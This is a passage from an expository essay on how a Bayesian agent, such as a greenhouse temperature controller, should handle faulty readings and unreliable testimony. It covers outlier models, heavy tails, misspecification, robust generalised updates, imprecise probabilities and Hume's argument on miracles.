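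In another of Schwarz's cases, looking is evidence of what someone else has done. A reliable predictor has put $1 in a black box if she predicted that you would look out of the window, and $2 in a white box if she predicted that you wouldn't. You think the two predictions equally likely. Without looking, you take the white box, which is worth $1 on average. If you look, you become confident that she predicted you would, so you take the black box, which is worth 50 cents by your original probabilities. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that the guarantee also fails in games where an agent's acts alter the probabilities of the states. This problem rarely arises with a thermometer in a greenhouse, but it might with an informant who adapts to the listener.

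Finally, Good's theorem assumes that the agent has a single probability for each hypothesis. An agent that knows only that its fault rate lies between 0.01 and 20 per cent may prefer to work with the whole range. Bradley and Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad?* (2016) that the theorem does not hold for such agents under the plausible existing decision rules. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) examines a cautious agent that judges each policy by its worst case. Free information can harm this agent if it has to act on the signal, but not if it may choose a policy that ignores the signal.

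### What the agent learns from a reading

The controller can use the 35.2 without having to raise its estimate of the temperature, because it has learned only that the thermometer reported 35.2 °C, not that the air is at 35.2 °C. Neth makes the same distinction about a stranger at a racecourse who offers a tip. The bettor learns what the stranger says, and the stranger may be lying or clueless. "The thermometer reported 35.2" is true even if the thermometer is broken, so the controller can accept it with certainty and still doubt that the air is hot.

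Sometimes an agent isn't sure even what the report was, for example because its log is partly garbled. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey devised a rule for updating on uncertain evidence, and *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extended Good's result to agents that follow this rule.

The possibility of a fault enters the calculation through the likelihood. If ε is the probability of a fault, the likelihood of a reading r when the air is at θ is

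P(r | θ) = (1 − ε) × (probability of r from a working thermometer at θ) + ε × (probability of r from a faulty one)

This has the same form as Huber's contamination model, except that the Bayesian has to specify the distribution of faulty readings.

Suppose the controller is practically certain that the air is at 20 °C, and a working thermometer's readings vary around that value with a standard deviation of 0.3 °C. Let ε be 0.01, and let faulty readings be spread evenly over a 100-degree range. A fault then contributes 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per degree to the probability of any reading in that range. A working thermometer contributes 0.99 × 1.33 = 1.32 per degree at 20 °C, where 1.33 is the peak height of the normal curve, and its contribution falls rapidly as readings move away from 20 °C. If the reading is 20 °C, the thermometer is therefore about 13,000 times as likely to be working as faulty.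 The two contributions are equal about 1.3 °C, or 4.4 standard deviations, from the expected value, and beyond that a fault is more likely.

| Reading | Distance in standard deviations | Probability of a fault | Share of its normal weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20.6 °C | 2 | 0.06% | 99.9% |
| 20.9 °C | 3 | 0.7% | 99.3% |
| 21.2 °C | 4 | 18% | 82% |
| 21.3 °C | 4.3 | 48% | 52% |
| 21.5 °C | 5 | 95% | 5% |
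| 21.8 °C | 6 | 99.98% | 0.02% |

The last column is the probability that the thermometer was working. If the controller is slightly unsure of the air temperature, it can make one estimate that uses the reading at full weight and another that ignores it. It then averages the two, weighting the first by this probability and the second by the remainder. A reading's effect on the estimate depends on its weight times its distance, which grows until the reading is about 1.1 °C away and then falls sharply, much as it does with Tukey's biweight. Anscombe's rule for five readings would instead keep a reading 0.85 °C from the mean at full weight and drop one 0.87 °C away.

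The crossover moves surprisingly little with the assumed fault rate. If σ is the standard deviation and R the range of faulty readings, its distance from the expected value is

σ × √(2 ln[(1 − ε)R ÷ (εσ√(2π))])

The crossover depends only weakly on the fault rate, which enters the formula through the square root of a logarithm. Sharma and colleagues found fault rates from below 0.01 per cent to nearly 20 per cent. The crossover is at 1.6 °C for a fault rate of 0.01 per cent and 1.1 °C for 20 per cent, so an agent that is wrong about its fault rate by a factor of 2,000 moves its crossover by only half a degree. The fault rate mattered far more in the first greenhouse calculation because that one compared a fault with real heat, whereas this one compares it only with ordinary noise. A controller certain that the air is at 20 °C will attribute any reading far from that to a fault, even if the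 heater has jammed.

A reading given almost no weight should still not be deleted, because it contains information about the thermometer. Suppose the controller is unsure how often the thermometer fails, and its belief is equivalent to having seen one fault in 100 readings. After a reading that is almost certainly faulty, the estimated fault rate nearly doubles, to two in 101. A controller that deleted each bad reading and all record of it would keep relying on a failing thermometer. Anscombe's claim that a reading known to be a gross error can be forgotten therefore holds only if the agent has nothing more to learn about how often such errors happen.

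Verdinelli and Wasserman (1991), in *Bayesian analysis of outlier problems using the Gibbs sampler*, applied a similar mixture to Charles Darwin's data on 15 height differences between cross-fertilised and self-fertilised plants. Two of the differences, −67 and −48, look suspiciously low. The method alternates between two steps. The first takes as given which observations are outliers, corrects them and draws plausible values for the average and spread. The second takes those values as given and calculates each observation's probability of being an outlier. With an assumed outlier rate of 5 per cent, the lowest value had a probability of almost 40 per cent of being an outlier, and the next lowest slightly over 20 per cent. The probability that there were no outliers was about 44 per cent. A rejection rule would have to keep or drop each value, although the data don't settle whether either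 is an outlier. When Verdinelli and Wasserman treated the outlier rate as unknown, their estimate of the average difference hardly changed.

### Heavy tails

A more general solution is to change the shape of the error distribution, and the mixture is one example. The normal curve makes very large errors so improbable that an agent using it will move its estimate a long way to avoid assuming one. A heavy-tailed distribution gives large errors far more probability, so the agent can treat the reading as wrong instead.

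Bruno de Finetti argued in 1961 that Bayesians need no separate procedure for rejecting outliers. The error distribution determines how much each observation counts, and with some distributions a distant observation counts for almost nothing. Philip Dawid in 1973 and Anthony O'Hagan in 1979 worked out what the distribution must look like for this to happen.

Nuclear TALENT's *Bayesian methods to deal with outliers*, a set of teaching notes, compares the normal curve with Student's t distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails. The number ν sets how heavy they are, with smaller values giving heavier tails. If a reading lies a distance d from the current estimate and σ is the scale of the errors, its pull on the estimate is

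normal errors: d/σ²

Student's t errors: (ν + 1)d ÷ (νσ² + d²)

The first grows without limit. The second grows while d is small, but once d² dominates the denominator it shrinks towards zero.

The next table gives a controller's estimate of the air temperature after a single reading, under four models of the thermometer's errors. The controller's prior is a normal curve centred on 20 °C with a standard deviation of 0.3 °C.

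| Model of the errors | Estimate after 35.2 °C | Estimate after 5,000 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 0.3 °C | 27.6 °C | 2,510 °C |
| Normal, with a 1% chance that the standard deviation is 15 °C | 20.01 °C | 22.0 °C |
| Double exponential, standard deviation 0.3 °C | 20.4 °C | 20.4 °C |
| Student's t, ν = 4, scale 0.3 °C | 20.03 °C | 20.00 °C |

With normal errors, the controller settles on 27.6 °C, halfway between its prior and the reading. The standard deviation of this estimate is only 0.21 °C, even though 27.6 °C is about 25 standard deviations from both the prior and the reading. The second model is a mixture in which faulty readings also follow a normal curve. That curve is wide, so the reading's pull is weak, but it still grows without limit as the reading gets further away. The double exponential distribution, whose probability falls by the same factor with every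 extra degree, gives every distant reading the same pull, as Huber's estimator does. The pull vanishes only with Student's t.

The condition on the tails comes from comparing two possible temperatures. Measure everything from 20 °C, and let f be the error distribution. A reading r favours an air temperature of θ over one of 0 by the ratio

f(r − θ) ÷ f(r)

If this ratio approaches 1 as r grows, a very distant reading provides almost no evidence for one plausible temperature over another, and the agent is left with its prior. For Student's t the ratio approaches 1, because an error of 5,000 degrees is about as probable as an error of 4,999. For the double exponential it approaches a constant other than 1, and for normal errors it grows without limit when θ is on the same side as the reading. The prior must also have light enough tails, or temperatures close to the reading will keep enough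 probability to affect the posterior.

Heavy tails can arise from uncertainty about the size of the measurement error. Sivia, in *Dealing with Duff Data*, supposes that an instrument's stated error is only a lower limit, since makers usually determine it under ideal conditions. Averaging over the possible larger values gives a distribution with a narrow peak and long tails. The Nuclear TALENT notes derive Student's t similarly, by averaging normal curves of different widths.

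Exchanging the prior and the error distribution reverses the result. Suppose the thermometer's errors are normal, but the controller's prior for the air temperature is a Student's t, because heaters occasionally jam. After a reading of 35.2 °C, the controller estimates 35.17 °C, treating its own prior as the outlier. If both distributions are the same Student's t, the posterior has two equal peaks, one near 20 °C and one near 35 °C. Reporting the average of 27.6 °C would be a mistake, because the controller considers that temperature very unlikely. The choice of tails therefore depends on whether the agent finds a large fault or a large change in the air easier to believe, and that judgement can't be derived from the mathematics.

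Several distant readings that agree are harder to dismiss than one. If the controller's prior and errors are both Student's t with ν = 4, a second independent reading at 35.2 °C makes the peak there about ten million times as high as the one near 20 °C. With a normal prior, however, the controller responds far too slowly. It needs about 80 readings at 35.2 °C to conclude that the air is hot, which takes an hour and twenty minutes at one reading a minute. These calculations assume independent errors, so they don't apply to a stuck thermometer.

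### The outlier as a sign of a bad model

Sivia writes that the classical problem of outliers "does not really exist" for a Bayesian, because finding one shows that the model is inadequate. If the model allowed for everything that could happen, no reading would need special treatment. He simulated data along a straight line with a slope of 10 and an intercept of 350, and added a large spurious signal. Least squares, the standard method for normal errors, gave a slope of −1.5 ± 0.8, which has the wrong sign and is about 14 error bars from the true value. Sivia's cautious model, in which any stated error might be too small, gave 10.0 ± 1.7. A model that treated the data as a mixture of good and bad points gave 9.7 ± 0.9. Neither model discarded any points. The cautious model's error bars were about twice as wide because it treated every point as suspect.

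The physicist E. T. Jaynes took a similar view. In *Outliers and robustness* (2003), a chapter of his probability textbook, he connects outliers with what he calls the "resurrection of dead hypotheses". An agent can ignore a very improbable hypothesis for years, until it gets a reading that would be even more improbable under any of the hypotheses it favours. In the greenhouse mixture, the probability of a fault rises from 1 per cent to near certainty in a single minute. This can happen only if the agent gave the fault some probability to begin with.

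In *Robustness in the Strategy of Scientific Model Building*, Box (1979) extended the argument to robust statistics in general. He thought statisticians should apply classical methods to more realistic models instead of inventing special estimators for bad data. He argued that any such estimator "implies some unstated model", which should be made explicit. Huber's estimator, for example, maximises the likelihood if errors are assumed to have a normal centre and double exponential tails. An agent that adopts the estimator without stating this assumption may not notice it, and so may never check it against the thermometer's record.

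Box also complained that statisticians concentrated on outliers and heavy tails while neglecting other failures, such as errors that depend on earlier errors. The greenhouse example supports his point, since a controller whose error model has well-chosen heavy tails can still accept false readings from a thermometer that fails for 100 minutes at a time.

A robust statistician could reasonably reply that the median's guarantee holds whatever the faulty readings look like, whereas the Bayesian mixture depends on an assumed distribution for them. Suppose the thermometer's actual fault is to report 21.0 °C. The controller that assumes faulty readings are spread evenly over 100 degrees gives such a reading only a 2 per cent probability of being faulty, and so uses it at almost full weight. A better model would handle this fault, but its designer would have to anticipate the fault.

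Box knew that a modeller cannot anticipate every departure from the standard assumptions. A model that allows for heavy tails may still overlook errors that are skewed or correlated in time. Box therefore recommended building in the few departures that are both likely and damaging, fitting the model, and then inspecting the residuals for anything it missed. Sivia warns that an automatic method can make people too lazy to inspect the residuals. Because the method copes so well with strange readings, people may never ask what caused those readings or whether the fault could be repaired.

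## Where the Bayesian answer runs out

A Bayesian agent can discount a faulty reading only if it already gave that kind of fault some probability. The mixture model did this for the greenhouse thermometer, but no designer can list everything that might go wrong with a channel. A model is misspecified when its hypotheses don't include the process that produced the data. The agent can still compute a posterior in that case, but it can look precise and be badly wrong.

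### More data, more confidence, same error

Suppose the controller models every reading as the true temperature plus a normal error with a standard deviation of 0.3 °C. Its model doesn't allow for faults and has a flat prior over the temperature. From the five greenhouse readings, it estimates the air temperature at 23.0 °C, give or take 0.13 °C. It therefore assigns almost no probability to temperatures near 20 °C or 35 °C, although those are the only two plausible answers.

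Collecting more readings makes this worse. Suppose the air stays at 20 °C for a day while a random fifth of the readings come out at 35.2 °C. After 1,440 readings, the estimate is 23.04 °C with a standard deviation of 0.008 °C, so the true temperature is more than 380 standard deviations away. If the controller also learns the size of the errors from the data, it settles on a much larger value, about 6.1 °C, and the standard deviation of its estimate rises to 0.16 °C. The estimate is still 23.04 °C, which leaves the true temperature 19 standard deviations away.

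The estimate settles at 23.04 °C because of what Bayesian updating does when every hypothesis is false. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, reviews the theory. Under certain regularity conditions, the posterior concentrates on the hypothesis that is closest to the truth as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If g is the true distribution of readings and p_θ is the distribution that hypothesis θ predicts, this is

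D(g, p_θ) = average, over readings y drawn from g, of log[g(y) ÷ p_θ(y)]

For normal errors, −log p_θ(y) is (y − θ)²/2σ² plus a constant, and the θ that minimizes its average is the mean of all the readings, good and bad. Outliers have so much influence because −log p_θ(y) grows without limit as p_θ(y) approaches zero. A few readings that are almost impossible under θ can therefore outweigh hundreds that θ predicts well.

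The controller also understates its uncertainty. Over many such days its estimate would vary with a standard deviation of 0.16 °C, twenty times the figure it reports. Jewson points out that more data weakens the influence of a bad prior but generally does not correct a bad model.

The closest hypothesis may also be useless for the question the agent cares about. In *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013) consider an agent that fits a normal curve and gets the mean and standard deviation exactly right. Its estimate of the probability of a value six standard deviations from the mean can still be too low by a factor of 14 million. They call this comparison almost perversely extreme, since even a moderate amount of data would usually reveal such a bad fit. But tails fatter than the normal curve's can be hard to detect.

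### When Bayes misses even the least bad model

The regularity conditions matter. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) describes a simple simulation in which the posterior moved away from the best available hypothesis. A fair coin toss determined how each data point was generated. On heads, x was drawn at random between −1 and 1, and y was zero plus normal noise. On tails, x and y were both exactly 0. The agent could choose among polynomial curves up to degree 50, each with the same amount of noise at every x. These included the flat line y = 0, which gave the best predictions, was closest to the truth and had a substantial prior. After 100 points, the agent's predictions nevertheless followed an overfitted curve that did badly on new data.

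The tails points, which Grünwald and van Ommen call in-liers, caused the trouble even though they lie exactly on the correct line. The agent did very well when trained on the heads points alone. The model was wrong because it had equal noise everywhere, when there was none at x = 0. A mixture of many curves that agree near x = 0 and disagree elsewhere predicts a smaller spread near x = 0 than elsewhere, so it can fit the pattern of noise better than any single hypothesis can. The posterior favours this mixture even though its average curve predicts y poorly.

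Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose the example to be nasty, and say that whether real data behave this way needs further study. But in-liers can have ordinary causes, such as a sensor that sometimes sends a stored typical value instead of a measurement.

### How small a change can matter

A nearly correct model gives nearly correct answers under some definitions of "nearly" but not others. A modeller who dismisses the greenhouse model as obviously bad because it left out faults therefore can't assume that a nearly correct model would fix the problem.

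Owhadi and colleagues first measure closeness by total variation distance, as in the earlier two-worlds argument. They also consider the Prokhorov metric, under which small shifts in the values also count as small changes, and models that agree only on a finite number of averages. Their main theorem requires that no hypothesis put much probability on any very small interval, which most standard continuous models satisfy. For any such model and prior, however small the allowed changes, the posterior estimates from the permitted models cover the whole range of answers that the original prior allowed if the measurements are fine enough. This holds for any number of readings.

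In one example, an agent has a single reading, 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1 and wants to estimate the mean of the distribution that produced it. Its first model gives an estimate of 0.5. A second model is almost identical, but it makes values in a tiny interval around 0.5 a billion times less probable unless the mean is close to 1. The interval is so narrow that the two models barely differ in total variation. Given the same reading, the second model gives an estimate close to 1.

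Rounding a thermometer's readings to tenths of a degree gives some protection against small changes in the model. If the air is at 20 °C, a working thermometer shows 20.0 about 13 per cent of the time, and changing the model by 0.01 in total variation can move that figure by at most one percentage point. But a model without faults gives a reading of 35.2 a probability of practically zero, and the same change could raise it to 1 per cent. The agent's conclusion then depends on the true temperatures at which 35.2 gets that extra probability, and the model's good record on ordinary readings doesn't show which ones those are.

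Small errors on ordinary readings can also accumulate. Owhadi and colleagues study a case where the greatest possible estimate of a certain probability is 0.5 before any data arrive. If the model fixes the probability of each reading only to within a factor γ, the greatest possible estimate after n readings is

1 ÷ (1 + γ^(−2n))

With γ = 1.1, this is 0.87 after ten readings and above 0.999 after fifty.

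The obvious objection is that nobody would write a model with a gap exactly where the reading later falls. Owhadi and colleagues answer that the worst case in any such sensitivity analysis depends on the data, and that an agent can't learn without this instability. If every hypothesis gave the data the same probability, the agent's conclusions would be perfectly stable, but it would learn nothing. The objection still seems a good reason not to read the theorem as a forecast, since a modeller who fixes the model in advance would be very unlikely to leave a gap in that exact place. Owhadi and colleagues suggest asking how often, over possible datasets, two priors would lead to different answers. *Brittleness of Bayesian inference and new Selberg formulas* (2013) adds that the problem doesn't appear to be mainly due to the Bayesian method.

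Other measures of closeness restore stability. In *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems*, Sprungk (2019) takes the difference between the log-likelihoods that two models give to the data actually received and averages it over the prior. The model with the gap is far from the original on this measure, because the natural logarithm of a billion is about 21. Sprungk proves that if two models are close in this sense, their posteriors are close too.

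The stability is weakest for the suspect readings the agent is trying to judge, so the choice of model matters most there. Sprungk's bound weakens as the evidence falls, where "evidence" means the probability that the prior and the model together gave to the data. Cvetković and Lie (2025), in *Upper and lower bounds for local Lipschitz stability of Bayesian posteriors*, show that the posterior itself generally becomes more sensitive as the evidence falls, so the weakening isn't just due to a loose bound. The greenhouse controller shows the same pattern. With its earlier prior around 20 °C, normal errors and Student's t errors give estimates within about 0.01 °C of each other after a reading of 20.2 °C, but 7.6 °C apart after a reading of 35.2 °C.

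### First repair: a larger model

Jaynes and Box would respond by adding the missing hypotheses. The agent then updates as usual and keeps the guarantees of ordinary Bayesian updating, including Good's result that free information never lowers the agent's expected utility.

It is hard to know when to stop adding to the model, because there is always another departure to allow for. Each addition means estimating more quantities from the same data, which usually makes the estimates less precise. Box suggests treating the error term as a list of causes nobody has identified yet. If the greenhouse residuals are large every day at two in the afternoon, the keeper may find that the sun strikes the thermometer then, and can move sunshine from the error term into the model.

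A catch-all hypothesis such as "something else went wrong" doesn't avoid the work, because it too needs a distribution of faulty readings.

Adding the wrong kind of hypotheses can even do harm. In their main experiment, Grünwald and van Ommen offered the agent either 50 or 100 predictors, of which only four mattered. When the noise assumption was correct, the extra predictors made no difference. When it was wrong, the agent needed far more data to recover with 100 predictors than with 50, because the extra predictors gave it more ways to err without improving its model of the noise.

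Informants are especially hard to model because they choose what to pass on. Suppose a contractor takes five readings and reports only the lowest. If the errors are normally distributed, the lowest reading is on average 0.35 °C below the true temperature, so the controller can correct for the selection if it knows the rule. If the contractor took a hundred readings, the correction would be 0.75 °C. In general, the agent should update on the informant's choice to report something as well as on the content of the report.

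Abram Demski, a researcher in agent foundations, argued in a 2020 essay on filtered evidence that following this principle can be impossible for any computer, even when the speaker is simple. A speaker might run a short program that searches for proofs in arithmetic and announces each theorem it finds. The listener can predict each announcement by running the same program. If the listener gives this program some probability and is sure that the speaker is honest, then, on the assumption that the speaker is running it, the listener must be certain that every statement the program will ever announce is true and that its negation is false. The listener's probabilities would therefore separate all the provable statements from all the refutable ones, which logicians have proved no algorithm can do. A real listener has to give something up, for example by letting its beliefs about arithmetic lag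 behind its beliefs about what the speaker will say. The result concerns a demanding ideal and doesn't affect a case like the contractor with five readings, but it rules out a fully general version of the first repair.

### Second repair: a different update

Instead of describing every fault, the agent can change how it learns from readings. The oldest proposal is Jeffrey's rule, for an agent that isn't certain what it observed. If the possible observations are E₁, E₂ and so on, and the agent's new probability for each is qᵢ, its new probability for a hypothesis H is

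P_new(H) = sum over i of qᵢ × P(H | Eᵢ)

In the earlier example, the controller gives a jammed heater a probability of 10 per cent before it reads the thermometer. A high reading would raise this to 84 per cent and a normal one would lower it to 0.6 per cent. If the log is smudged and the controller assigns a 70 per cent probability to the entry being "high", Jeffrey's rule puts the probability of a jam at 0.7 × 84 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 59 per cent.

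But Jeffrey's rule takes the 70 per cent as given. That figure has to be the controller's final probability that the reading was "high", after allowing for how rare high readings are. If it describes only the look of the smudge, so that such a smudge is 7/3 times as likely to come from "high" as from "normal", the probability of a high reading is only 23 per cent, and that of a jammed heater is 20 per cent. The rule also assumes that the smudge leaves each P(H | Eᵢ) unchanged, which is false if a smudged log is a sign of a broken thermometer. The rule therefore handles doubt about what the channel reported, but the agent still needs a model of whether the report is reliable.

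#### Powers and losses

A second proposal raises the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1, often called the learning rate:

posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) × p(y₁ | θ)^η × … × p(yₙ | θ)^η

With η = 1 this is ordinary Bayes, and with η = 0 the agent never learns. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2016) gave a more general rule, in which any loss function ℓ can replace the negative log-likelihood:

posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) × exp(−w × [ℓ(θ, y₁) + … + ℓ(θ, yₙ)])

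The number w sets the weight of the data relative to the prior. Jewson explains that this posterior is the best compromise between fitting the data, measured by the loss, and staying close to the prior, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It doesn't require any hypothesis to be true. If w is fixed, the agent also ends up with the same beliefs whether it processes the readings in one batch or several, which is one kind of coherence.

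Raising the likelihood to a power η below 1 widens the posterior but doesn't correct its centre, as a new loss can. The centre stays where the bad readings have pulled it, at least once the data outweigh the prior. To make the greenhouse controller's reported uncertainty match the real scatter of its estimates, η would have to be about 1/412. Each reading would then count for that fraction of its normal weight, but the controller would still settle on 23.04 °C.

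A loss that grows more slowly can move the centre. Jewson, Smith and Holmes (2023), in *On the Stability of General Bayesian Inference*, favour one based on the β-divergence:

ℓ(θ, y) = −p(y | θ)^(β−1) ÷ (β − 1) + (1/β) × (integral of p(z | θ)^β over all z)

For the greenhouse thermometer, the integral is the same at every temperature, so a reading's influence is its influence under ordinary Bayes multiplied by a weight, p(y | θ)^(β−1), which is smaller for improbable readings. With β = 1.22, a reading three standard deviations from the centre gets 37 per cent of the weight of a reading at the centre, and one fifty standard deviations away gets practically none.

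Jewson and colleagues drew 1,000 observations, about 90 per cent of them from a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and the rest from a wider one centred on 5. They fitted a normal model and a Student's t model that look almost the same when plotted. Ordinary Bayesian updating gave very different predictions under the two models. The β-divergence update gave similar predictions under both, and these matched the main group of observations. Jewson and colleagues also proved that the β-divergence update's predictions are stable across a practical range of similar models, whereas for ordinary Bayesian updating they could guarantee this only for a very strict class.

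#### Coarsening

Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, change what the agent conditions on. An ordinary Bayesian asks how probable θ is, given that the model produced exactly these data. A coarsened posterior supposes instead that the model produced some ideal dataset X, and that the observed data x lie within a distance R of it:

posterior(θ) = P(θ | distance(X, x) < R)

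If the distance is an estimate of the Kullback–Leibler divergence and R has an exponential prior with mean 1/α, this is approximately a power posterior with η = α/(α + n), where n is the number of readings. All n readings together then count as nα/(α + n) uncorrupted ones, which is always less than α, so the agent never becomes more certain than α uncorrupted readings would make it. With α = 100, a day of 1,440 readings counts as about 94, and a million count as just under 100.

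The table compares the updates on the same day of readings, each starting with no prior information about the temperature. The air is at 20 °C and a fifth of the readings are false.

| Update | Estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bayes, normal errors | 23.04 °C | 0.008 °C |
| Power posterior, η = 1/412 | 23.04 °C | 0.16 °C |
| Coarsened posterior, α = 100 | 23.04 °C | 0.03 °C |
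| β-divergence loss, β = 1.22 | 20.00 °C | 0.009 °C, if well calibrated |
| Ordinary Bayes with a fault hypothesis | 20.00 °C | 0.009 °C |

This version of coarsening suits many small departures from the model better than a few gross ones. Total variation distance would work better here, because it puts a model centred on 20 °C only about 0.2 away from the day's data and one centred on 23 °C almost as far away as possible. *Robustifying likelihoods by optimistically re-weighting data* (2023) notes that the coarsened likelihood would be quite hard to calculate directly for such a distance, and approximates the likelihood's maximum for large samples by giving the data points different weights.

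#### What the new updates cost

All these methods have a setting that someone must choose. Multiplying a loss by ten doesn't change the value the agent learns about, but it makes the agent far more confident, so w needs calibrating. Grünwald and van Ommen choose η by trying 25 values between 1 and 1/256. For each value, they go through the data in order and score how well hypotheses drawn from the current posterior predict the next point. In the coin-tossing example, this led to an η of about 0.4 and good predictions. Letting the agent choose η by Bayes' theorem didn't work, because it tended to pick values close to 1. *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes* (Li, Nguyen and Lai, 2026) reports that choosing the tolerance for coarsening takes dozens of runs of a slow simulation, and that the method can fail in simple situations.

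The agent also learns more slowly when its model is right. With the β-divergence loss, it needs only about 5 per cent more readings in the greenhouse, but raising the likelihood to a low power η can remove all the value a good reading has under ordinary Bayes. The controller should open the vents if the probability of a jammed heater is above one in six. With η = 0.1, a high reading raises this probability from 10 per cent to only 14, so the vents stay shut whatever the thermometer shows. Good's proof doesn't cover these updates, because it relies on the posterior being the prior times the likelihood.

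An agent that learns continuously also carries approximation errors forward, because each posterior becomes the next prior. *A global Lipschitz stability perspective for understanding approximate approaches* (2025) proves that the posterior is stable under changes to the prior, and develops error bounds for sequential approximate methods. This stability limits the damage from approximation, but not from a likelihood that omits a fault. General Bayes with a fixed loss and weight suits such an agent well, and Jewson's review includes a 2023 method that uses a robust loss to detect changes in a stream of data. Coarsening suits it less well, because the agent has to keep reducing the weight of its old readings as new ones arrive. With α = 100, a reading has almost full weight when it is the only one and half weight once there are 100.

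### Third repair: a set of probabilities

An agent that can't justify one probability can use a whole set and prepare for the worst member. Huber's contamination model supplies a natural set. If π₀ is the agent's best guess at a prior, the set contains every prior of the form

(1 − ε)π₀ + εq

where q can be any distribution. The agent updates each member separately and reports the lowest and highest results.

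In the first greenhouse calculation, a reading above 30 °C gave a fault a probability of 83 per cent. If ε is one in a thousand, the probability of a fault before the reading lies between about 0.1 and 0.2 per cent. After the reading, it lies between 31 per cent, if the extra thousandth of probability is assigned to real heat, and 91 per cent, if it is assigned to a fault. The wide range accurately reflects how little the agent knows, but the controller still has to decide what to do with the vents.

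*Parameter estimation with a class of outer probability measures* (Houssineau, 2018) uses a simpler object that can serve as an upper limit on probabilities. Each hypothesis gets a credibility between 0 and 1, and the credibility of a group of hypotheses is that of its most credible member. An agent that knows nothing about the fault rate doesn't need to assume one, because it can give both "working" and "faulty" a credibility of 1. If faulty readings are spread over 100 degrees, an ordinary reading of 20.2 °C lowers the credibility of a fault to about 0.01. If the controller is sure the air is at 20 °C, a reading of 35.2 °C leaves the credibility of a fault at 1 and lowers that of "working" to practically 0. The drawback is that credibilities are not additive, so those of two exclusive hypotheses can add up to 2, and a credibility of 1 means only that nothing counts against the hypothesis.

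Free information can harm an agent that uses a set of probabilities. Suppose someone installs a lamp that should light when the heater has jammed, but the wiring may be reversed, so that it lights when the heater is fine. The controller has no idea how likely this is, and lets the probability q of correct wiring be anything from 0 to 1. Before looking at the lamp, it gives a jammed heater a probability of exactly 10 per cent and keeps the vents shut, for an expected utility of −10. After it looks, the probability of a jam can be anything from 0 to 1, depending on q, whether the lamp is on or off. Statisticians call this dilation. The worst outcome is now −100 with the vents shut and −20 with them open, so a cautious controller opens them whatever the lamp shows. At the original 10 per cent probability of a jam, opening them has an expected utility of −18, which is 8 units worse than if the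 controller had not looked.

Infra-Bayesianism handles this case differently. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced the theory in 2020 for agents that are much smaller than the world they live in and so can't have a complete hypothesis about it. A hypothesis in their theory is a set of probability distributions. For example, the set could include every distribution in which readings taken at even minutes are sound, with no restriction on those taken at odd minutes. The agent chooses the policy (a plan for every possible observation) with the best worst case.

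To stick to its plan after an observation, the agent keeps two things for each member of the set: the unnormalised probabilities of what may still be true, and the expected utility from the observations that didn't occur. Suppose the controller planned to keep the vents shut whatever the lamp shows, and the lamp is on. The part of the plan for an unlit lamp contributes −10(1 − q). Adding this to the value of each act gives

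keep them shut: −10q − 10(1 − q) = −10

open them: −18(1 − q) − 10(1 − q) = −28(1 − q), which is −28 at worst

The controller keeps the vents shut and is no worse off for having looked at the lamp. But its decisions now depend on what would have happened if the lamp had been off, which an ordinary Bayesian agent can ignore.

If the true distribution is in the set, the agent's expected utility is at least as high as in the worst case it planned for. This guarantee doesn't apply if the true distribution is outside the set, but a very large set can make the agent too cautious to learn. The controller above ignores the lamp forever, even though most electricians wire lamps correctly. It should follow the lamp only if it can rule out every q below about 0.64. It could do this by testing the wiring once with a heater it knows is working.

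## When a strong belief justifies rejecting a report

A cautious agent may ignore a warning lamp because it knows too little about the wiring, but an agent can also reject a report because it already knows a lot about the world. If a visitor tells the greenhouse keeper that it is snowing inside, she can conclude that he is wrong without working out whether he is joking or confused. It is harder to say how strong a belief must be to justify this, and what stops an agent from rejecting every unwelcome report.

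### Hume's maxim

The classic argument is in the philosopher David Hume's *Of Miracles* (1748). When someone tells him that a dead man has come back to life, Hume asks whether it is more probable that the event happened or that the speaker is lying or mistaken, and says he will "always reject the greater miracle". He holds that testimony can establish a miracle only if its being false would be even more miraculous than the event.

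Bayes' theorem gives a more exact version. If M is the event, then

P(M | report) ÷ P(not M | report) = [P(M) ÷ P(not M)] × [P(report | M) ÷ P(report | not M)]

The agent should believe the report if the right-hand side is greater than 1. In *Weighing Up Hume on Miracles*, Peter Millican (2025) illustrates this with a test that is right 99.9 per cent of the time, for a disease that affects one person in a million. If a billion people take the test, 1,000 have the disease and 999 of them test positive, but so do 999,999 of the healthy people. A positive result is therefore about 1,001 times as likely to be false as true.

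But the comparison is easy to get wrong. Suppose a newspaper that misreports lottery results 1 per cent of the time reports that ticket 271828 has won a lottery with a million tickets. The odds are 99 to 1 that the report is true, because a mistaken newspaper could have printed any of the 999,999 losing numbers, and the probability that it would falsely print this one is about one in a hundred million. Hume's maxim seems to require readers to disbelieve the report by about 10,000 to 1, since the paper's overall error rate of one in 100 is far higher than the ticket's one-in-a-million chance of winning. George Campbell and Richard Price raised objections of this kind in the 1760s, though Millican notes that neither explained exactly where Hume's argument fails.

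Millican's corrected maxim compares the probability of an event M with the probability of this particular false report, given that M did not happen. If m is the prior of M, and T and F are the probabilities of the report when M did and did not happen, the report is credible when mT > (1 − m)F. As long as T is less than 1 − m, this can hold only if F is less than m. The same correction applies to instruments. Air temperatures of 84 °C and 85 °C are about equally improbable in a greenhouse, but the DS18B20 chip's default reading after power-up is 85 °C, so a reading of 85 is much less credible than a reading of 84.

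Hume also thought that uniform experience amounts to a "proof" against a miracle. *Bayes, Hume, and Miracles* (Earman, 1993) considers whether this means that the miracle has probability zero. If so, no testimony could change the agent's mind, and physicists would be wasting their money when they look for the decay of a proton, which nobody has ever seen. If the probability is merely tiny, enough independent witnesses can overcome it, though people who all heard the story from the same traveller count as only one witness. Suppose each independent witness would report the event with probability p if it happened and q if it did not. Then n such reports multiply the odds of the event by (p/q)ⁿ. With a prior of one in a hundred million, p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, nine reports are enough to make the event more probable than not.

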